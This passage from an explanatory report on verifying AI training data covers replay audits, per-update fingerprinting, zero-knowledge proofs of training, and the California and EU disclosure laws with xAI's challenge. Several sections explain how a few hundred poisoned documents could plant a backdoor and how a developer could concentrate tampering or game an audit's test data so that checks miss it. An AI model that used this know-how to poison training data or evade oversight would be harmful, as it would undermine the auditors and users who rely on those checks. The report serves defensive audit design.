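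Replaying 300 segments takes 3% of the computing used in the original run, or about $1.3 million for the $42 million training run priced earlier. If the original run took 100 days, the replay would take three days on the developer's own cluster, and longer for an auditor with fewer chips.

Being able to start a replay at any segment also requires a saved checkpoint for each segment. A model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill about 8,100 terabytes. A replay also needs the training program's running averages, and saving those would multiply the storage several times. A developer could save fewer checkpoints, but then each replay would take longer.

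The odds in the table assume that a replay always exposes an altered segment, which is optimistic for poisoned data. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, each segment would contain 2 billion. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens would be less than a millionth of its segment, and its effect could easily be lost in rounding noise. If 250 such documents were spread over 250 segments, the auditor would very likely replay at least one of those segments but might well see nothing wrong.

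Replays can be exact if the developer makes its chips do every calculation in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this adds 1.6–8.2% to running time for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Fixing the order is much harder in large runs that split each layer across several chips, where it can slow some communication between them by 64–89%.

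If replays are exact, the developer's best strategy would be to hide everything in one segment, with a 3% risk of discovery. The auditor can raise that risk by using some replays on the segments where the weights moved unusually far. A large hidden dataset would probably move the weights that far, but a few hundred documents would not.

### Fingerprinting every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, do the replays during training, one update at a time. An update is a single adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. Their software works as follows:

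1. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the batch and the training program's running averages.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and averages, and links the record to the previous one with a hash.
3. A random number calculated from the finished record decides whether to check the update. The chance is 1% in their tests.
4. For a chosen update, the software repeats the calculation and compares the results.

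The developer learns which updates the software will check only after committing to the results. The software makes its temporary copies as it goes, so nobody has to store thousands of full checkpoints. To fingerprint the weights quickly, the software multiplies them by a fixed matrix that reduces them to a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes those numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights must either show up in this fingerprint or affect many weights, and a replay is more likely to catch a change that affects many weights.

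The record also lets a verifier ask whether the model trained on a particular passage. For every run of L tokens in a batch, the software calculates

(t₁aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L) mod p

where the t's are the numbers that stand for the tokens, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. This "rolling hash" is quick to update as the window moves along the text. A verifier calculates the same number for the passage and looks for it in the record. A match is evidence that the model saw those words, and no match means that no recorded batch contained that exact run. A paraphrase would escape.

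Liu and Sharma trained models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, on two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The same slowdown would add about $8 million to the cost of the $42 million run. They also tried to change the answers of a finished 100-million-parameter model without altering its fingerprint, but the fingerprint still revealed the changes.

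They report near-certain detection of undeclared data at the levels that matter for poisoning, but they spread the data evenly through training. Checking 1% of updates would catch at least one of 250 undeclared documents about 92% of the time if each were in a different update, but only 1% of the time if all were in one large batch. A single update may not be enough to plant a backdoor, though, and the experiments that found 250 documents sufficient had scattered them through training.

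The system's security also depends on Liu and Sharma's assumption that the developer cannot copy the program that signs the records, change it or forge its output. The program runs on the developer's own machines, in a form deliberately made hard to read. The assumption may be reasonable for students submitting results to the researchers' public leaderboard, but a frontier developer employs people who could spend months reverse-engineering the program. Running it in a secure enclave would make tampering harder.

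A verifier must also limit the number of attempts. A run with 300 altered updates has about a 5% chance of passing, so a developer that could restart unnoticed would eventually pass. Liu and Sharma count an abandoned run as a failure. Large training runs often stop because of faulty hardware, so an auditor would need a rule for restarts with a genuine cause.

Another assumption limits the length of the training code, since a developer could otherwise hide data inside it. The paper's guarantee against a developer falsely claiming that it left a text out applies only to a verifier who has both the model and the training data. A verifier with only the weights is still protected against undeclared data.

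Developers may object to the search feature more than to the slowdown. Anyone with the record and a copy of a book could search for the book's sentences, which publishers have spent years in court trying to do. A developer could give the record to an auditor without making it public.

This approach suits reinforcement learning better than a seed calculated from the whole dataset, because it records each batch as it arrives and so doesn't need the model's own attempts to exist in advance. But Liu and Sharma tested it only on pretraining. To cover reinforcement learning, the record would also have to show that the attempts came from the model and the scores from the declared graders.

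### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Each of these methods requires somebody to see the data or trust a program that does. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one showing that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset.

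Most of the work in training a language model is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. Many proof systems therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which lets an auditor confirm a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the developer claims that they total 10. The function f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives those four terms when x and y are each 0 or 1. The developer commits to the function, and the two sides proceed:

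1. The developer adds the terms over y and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The auditor checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, total 10.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 5, where the line has the value 23. The developer sends f(5, y), which is 11 + y. The auditor checks that 11 and 12 total 23.
3. The auditor picks a random y, say 7, where this line has the value 18. The developer uses the commitment to prove that f(5, 7) is 18.

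A developer that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x almost certainly lands where the false line is wrong. The developer would then have to send another false line in step 2, which the commitment would expose in step 3. Real systems choose x from so many values that a developer has almost no chance of escaping detection by luck. Each step halves the number of terms, so a billion terms need 30 steps.

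This basic version reveals a few values of the function, which zero-knowledge versions hide inside commitments. For operations that are not sums or products, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

### Proofs of training

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a complete system of this kind, ZkAudit. The developer commits to its dataset, takes the training order from a public source of random numbers, proves that each update followed from the committed data, and commits to the final weights. Anyone can later propose a question about the data or the model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it was computed from the committed data and weights. An audit can cost as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommender system.

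Those models are tiny by current standards. For language models, researchers have mostly proved LoRA fine-tuning, because it changes only a small set of added weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves an entire update, from the model's predictions to the change in the added weights, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds a committed list of data sources with a quota for each, so that a proof fails if the developer uses more of a source than it declared.

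Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid proving training in *zkLLMPoT* because it is so slow. They note that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per update for a modest image model. In their system, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. An unusually good score on a passage would suggest that the model had memorised it. But the proof covers only the score, not the data that produced the weights, so it has the same weakness as other membership tests.

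| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time or cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training, plus answers about the data or model | Image classifier | From $108 per audit |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA update | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds for 3–13 billion parameters |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA update within data quotas | Not stated | 17–31 seconds |
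| Liang and colleagues | A score on text the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |

The timings for Liao and colleagues come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), who warn that figures from different systems are not directly comparable. Checking a proof is far quicker than making one and takes less than half a second in the systems for which a time is reported.

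### The cost at frontier scale

According to Xia and colleagues, proving a LoRA update takes about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. AI chips are built for fast arithmetic on short numbers, while proofs use exact arithmetic on numbers that can be 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one update of a 7-billion-parameter model, storing and processing those values took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The job fit on one chip only because the software handled the layers one at a time.

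At that ratio, proving every update in the $42 million run would cost $42 billion. Pretraining changes all the weights, so the true ratio is probably higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving costs about 500,000 times as much as training, or $21 trillion for this run.

But nobody needs to prove every update. If the run had a million updates and the auditor chose 300 at random, proving those at 1,000 times their normal cost would add up to about 30% of the cost of the run, or $13 million. As with replays, if 1% of the updates had been tampered with, this would catch the tampering about 95% of the time.

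Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a version of this idea that needs less computation. Throughout training, the developer would publish Merkle roots of the model's intermediate results. The auditor would later pick an update and some random entries in its results, and the developer would prove only that those entries are correct. If an error affects 1% of the entries, a check of 4,605 random ones would miss it with a probability of about 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or one in 10²⁰. Devices on the cables between machines would keep independent hashes of the traffic, so the developer could not simply invent a training run.

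They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and that a proof of concept would take about three years. Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include several leading systems. The riskiest step in the plan is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, was done correctly.

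Replay in a secure setting looks more practical for now than zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running random samples of committed records on machines cut off from outside networks, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

Proofs may also reveal more than developers would like. ZkAudit hides the model's weights but not its architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs generally expose the training process, which is often a trade secret, because anyone checking a proof must know which procedure it covers. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer would instead commit to a private description of the procedure.

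### Questions about hidden data

An auditor may want a reliable answer to one question about the corpus more than proof of the whole training run. Once the developer has committed to the corpus, it can prove that a given program, run on the committed documents, produced a given count, such as the number of documents from one supplier or the number that mention a particular web address. This would solve a problem in the EleutherAI and OpenMined demonstration, where the evaluator had no proof that the search had run on the real data.

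Running a large classifier on billions of documents inside a proof would be extremely expensive, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues again suggest sampling. The developer proves that randomly chosen documents belong to the committed corpus and proves what a public classifier made of each one. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of documents needed:

n = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The developer would have to prove about 15,000 results to show with 95% confidence that the share of flagged documents is at most one percentage point above the share in the sample. That is precise enough to settle a dispute about political balance or the share of synthetic text, but not to find planted documents.

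A proof also does not correct faults in the program it covers. If a classifier misses half of all hazardous documents, the developer can still produce a valid proof that the classifier flagged very few. ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data either. If a corpus contained 250 planted documents, the developer could still prove that the model was trained on that corpus. If another model wrote some of the text, the proof would show that the text was in the corpus, but not what data the other model was trained on.

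### Valid certificates for bad models

Luck and colleagues show how a dishonest developer can exploit the difference between what a proof establishes and what people assume it establishes. In their attack, the developer knows the auditor's test data in advance and creates training data that makes a model do well on that test and badly elsewhere. Because the developer really does train on this data, every commitment opens correctly and every proof is valid. One model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was less than 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not detect the manipulation.

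One study of nine published schemes for certifying models found six at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because the papers proposing them describe audits with public test sets. The study recommends using test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The developer first commits to the model, and the auditor then draws fresh examples. If the developer learns much of a test set, the auditor cannot safely reuse it.

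Liang and colleagues follow that order, since the developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks any text. But if the auditor picked passages from a public benchmark, the model could already have trained on them.

The same attack would work on claims about a corpus. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers name the data filter before training and prove afterwards that few documents fail it. A developer that knew the filter could have a model reword hazardous pages until they passed, and the proof would still be correct. An auditor could prevent this by choosing a classifier or a list of search terms only after the developer had published the Merkle root of its corpus. The auditor would need a new classifier or list for the next model.

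## Disclosure laws and trade secrets: California, the European Union and xAI's challenge

Developers have little reason to publish a commitment to their training data, or to let an outsider search it, unless a law requires them to. California and the European Union both make developers publish a summary of the data, but neither requires a commitment or an outside search. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI has asked a federal appeals court to block it.

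### California's twelve topics

AB 2013, now section 3111 of California's Civil Code, covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 and offer to Californians, free or paid. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on its website. The table groups the twelve required topics into seven rows and adds what an auditor would still need.

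| Subject | What the developer must state | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether it bought or licensed them | Provenance records for individual documents |
| Purpose | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose | The mixing weights |
| Size and type | Number of data points, which can be a range; types of data points | The tokens the model actually trained on |
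| Legal status | Whether the data includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information | Which items, and how many |
| Processing | Whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why | Each filter's recall and threshold |
| Dates | Period of collection; date of first use | The order of training |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any in development | The model that wrote each item, and its instructions |

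The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence. It makes no exception for small companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each posted a summary. OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. xAI also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Anthropic covers the topics one by one and in more detail. But Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identifies a specific dataset.

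Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's summary appears to be written entirely by a model and that the companies aren't taking the law seriously. A model could write an accurate summary, so the style proves little. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check any of these summaries against the data.

Nobody yet knows whether such general answers are enough. The statute does not specify how detailed a summary must be, and as of January 2026 the state's attorney general had neither issued guidance nor taken action against anyone, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law* (Sokhansanj, 2026). AB 2013 contains no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law. Popular AI reports that California's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce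 the requirement.

Supporters of the law disagree about how much it can achieve. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label. A food inspector can buy a product and test whether its label is true, but AB 2013 provides no such test for training data. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), goes further, arguing that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done so. That is a good argument for an audit, but an AB 2013 summary would not settle the matter, because a developer could truthfully state that it had cleaned its data for safety whether its filter caught 40% or 99% of the hazardous documents.

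### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data. In its guidelines, the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The $42 million training run priced earlier would use 240 times that many operations. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

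Developers fill in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It covers both pretraining and post-training.

| Part of the template | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, meaning those that supply more than 3% of the public data of their type |
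| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of content |
| Web pages | Its crawlers, the dates of crawling, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |

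The list of domains is the most useful part for an outsider. A researcher could check it for state media, for example, but would not learn how much text came from each site or how often the developer used it. A large developer leaves out nine domains in ten, and a website set up to plant a few poisoned documents would probably be among those. Smaller companies have to list only 5% of their domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer. The size bands are much less informative, because a developer that trained on 15 trillion tokens would choose the same band as one that trained on 100 trillion.

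Developers could help outsiders spot problems like the sycophancy Olmo 3 picked up from its two Qwen teachers by naming the models that wrote their synthetic data. But the template does not require developers to say which model wrote the preferred answers and which wrote the rejected ones, and the difference between the two caused the sycophancy.

The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. The template accordingly requires the most detail about data that is already public and the least about private licensed data. It does not require developers to disclose mixing weights or filter thresholds. They may choose to add such details, but OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes filtering only vaguely.

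### What the Commission can demand

The Act also requires developers to keep fuller technical documentation, which the public does not see, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must explain how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered its data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias. An official could use it to start working out how the developer chose its data, which is not possible from either public summary.

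The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand further information and, if that is not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer for offences such as supplying misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

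The rules on evaluation mention access to the model, including its source code, but not to the training corpus. The Commission could argue that its separate power to demand information covers samples of the data, though a developer could respond that this power covers only documents about the data. The Act does not require the Commission to announce such demands, so the public may not hear about the first one.

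### xAI's claim that dataset information is property

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its own summary the next day. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law against the company until the case ends. The argument in xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relies mainly on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation:

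1. Information is a trade secret, and therefore property, if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret.
2. xAI's data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods meet that test. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for a limited time.
3. A secret loses its value when its owner has to publish it, so AB 2013 destroys xAI's property, and California offers no payment.

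The motion gives the example of a company building an AI system for lawyers. Many competitors would train on court websites, but a company that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, might have an advantage until the others learned of it.

xAI presents this both as an outright seizure of property and as a regulation that goes too far. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh says he knows of no successful claim of outright seizure involving trade secrets. To judge the milder claim, a court weighs the economic damage, the company's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the purpose of the government's action. xAI says that only its competitors would benefit, since consumers care how a model performs and not how many data points went into it.

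### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Both versions of the claim depend on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on their safety. Congress later allowed the agency to publish some of this research and to use it when considering competitors' products. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law promised when the company submitted each piece of research:

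| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No firm guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for material the company marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Notice that the EPA could use and disclose the research | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products. The Court also refused to block the statute, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

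By the same reasoning, a developer that starts training a model today knows about AB 2013 and can hardly expect to keep the required facts secret. xAI has a better argument about its older models. It began developing AI in early 2023, and the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, after xAI had released Grok-1 and Grok-2. Hattingh replies that the industry was so new that nobody could reasonably have assumed it would stay unregulated. He also notes that California requires many other businesses to disclose information, such as the chemicals in cleaning products.

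Under the Monsanto decision, developers might be entitled to compensation if legislators promised complete secrecy for audits and later let a regulator publish the findings. A law on confidential audits should therefore specify from the start what an auditor may make public.

### The ruling of March 2026

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction. He found that xAI had the right to sue because California had not ruled out taking action against the company, but that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had not described its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general industry knowledge. The company never alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and its complaint conceded that many AI companies'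 datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, so xAI could try again with specific evidence, presumably filed under seal.

xAI came closer with its argument under the First Amendment, which protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. It wanted the judge to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.

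The judge doubted that information about training data would be useless to consumers. But he had too little evidence to decide whether California was demanding more than it needed. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than an injunction requires. He was also unconvinced by xAI's complaint that the law never defines "dataset", since the company had used the word throughout its filing.

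xAI appealed on 17 March. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily. The lower court has paused the rest of the case, and developers must continue to comply.

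The standard the appeals court chooses could matter more than who wins. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a relaxed standard when a law helps consumers get accurate information about a product. Lawfare expects the decision to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws. A law requiring confidential audits would probably be easier to defend against this kind of challenge, because the developer would open its files to an auditor instead of making a public statement.

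### Which details are plausibly secret

xAI claims secrecy for its sources, sizes and methods alike, but some information about a corpus is much more plausibly secret than the rest.

| Information | Plausibly secret? |
|---|---|
| Mixing weights | Yes: a competitor could copy the result of expensive experiments |
| Exact filters and thresholds | Yes, but not the fact that the developer filters its data |
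| Names of paid suppliers | Often, unless the supplier has announced the deal |
| Instructions for writing synthetic data | Yes: a competitor could reuse them directly |
| Use of a web crawler | No: website owners can see its visits in their logs |
| Total number of tokens | Weakly: Meta published its figure for Llama 3.1 |
| Presence of copyrighted or personal material | No: almost any large web crawl contains both |

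Mixing weights can be secret even if every source is public, and xAI cites a ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. But AB 2013 does not clearly require developers to publish the weights. Hattingh similarly points out that a developer with an unusual method of filtering data can state that it filters its data without explaining how.

A safety auditor, however, would need the most valuable secrets in the table, including the mixing weights, the filters, the suppliers' names and the instructions for synthetic data. That need justifies giving an auditor access, but not publishing the information. Courts have used protective orders to let outside experts examine training data without making it public.

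Sokhansanj describes another compromise in SB 53, California's separate law on frontier AI safety, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. Readers have to trust the developer's judgement about what to redact. An auditor who had seen the full text could tell them whether the redactions concealed a safety problem.

xAI's motion argues that consumers would learn more from developers or "outside certifiers" who test how well models work. But test questions in the training data could make the certifiers' own results misleading. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief warning that undisclosed data can conceal such contamination, along with illegal material.

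### Would disclosure help attackers?

Some secrecy also protects the corpus from poisoning. If a developer published its filters, as the Allen Institute did, an attacker could run draft comments through them and post only those that passed. If the attacker also knew exactly which pages would enter the next corpus, they could plant 250 documents by posting on 250 pages instead of the roughly 190,000 estimated earlier.

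These are good reasons not to publish filters or full lists of pages, but they do not apply to the summaries developers have posted so far. An attacker learns nothing from the fact that OpenAI trains on public internet material. The European list of domains reveals more, though mostly about large websites that an attacker would have guessed. As Hattingh points out, outsiders can also use information about sources to assess the risk of poisoning. If a developer relied heavily on a wiki that anyone could edit, for example, researchers could warn it about suspicious changes.

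### Lists of contents and the reasons behind them

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would not explain why the developer chose them. Companies do not reveal how their crawlers select pages, for instance, although research has found that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr argues that developers build datasets through improvised decisions, then document them in a tidy account that leaves out the alternatives, so readers cannot contest the choices.

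This is a serious weakness in using a summary to investigate skew, because the right remedy depends on the cause. A developer could fix a faulty language detector, but it might have to negotiate with publishers if they had blocked its crawler. The objection is weaker for other problems. An abuse image is illegal whatever the reason for including it, and planted documents can create a backdoor even when the developer chose every source carefully.

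Orr's criticism of tidy stories also applies to explanations a developer writes for an auditor. Records from the time of the decision are better evidence. For example, if a team compared two filters and chose the one that removed less, the auditor should ask for the comparison results and the team's messages about them.

### Audit laws in three states

In 2026, Illinois, California and Virginia all passed laws on AI audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the main provisions:

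- Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance.
- California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to conduct an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors.

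None of the provisions it describes specifically covers training data. As under the White House accord, an auditor in Illinois would have grounds to examine the data if a developer's framework relied on a data filter. The working groups in California could go further and require an auditor who reports on a corpus to describe the sampling frame, the recall of each search and any data the developer failed to produce. The state will also have to decide what counts as an audit, since a broad definition could force academics who search a dataset for free to register.

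The TRAIN Act, which U.S. senators introduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work obtain a subpoena for the relevant records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it could show otherwise. The bill addresses copyright rather than safety, but a safety law could include a similar rule, so that a developer that withheld a dataset could not pass its audit.
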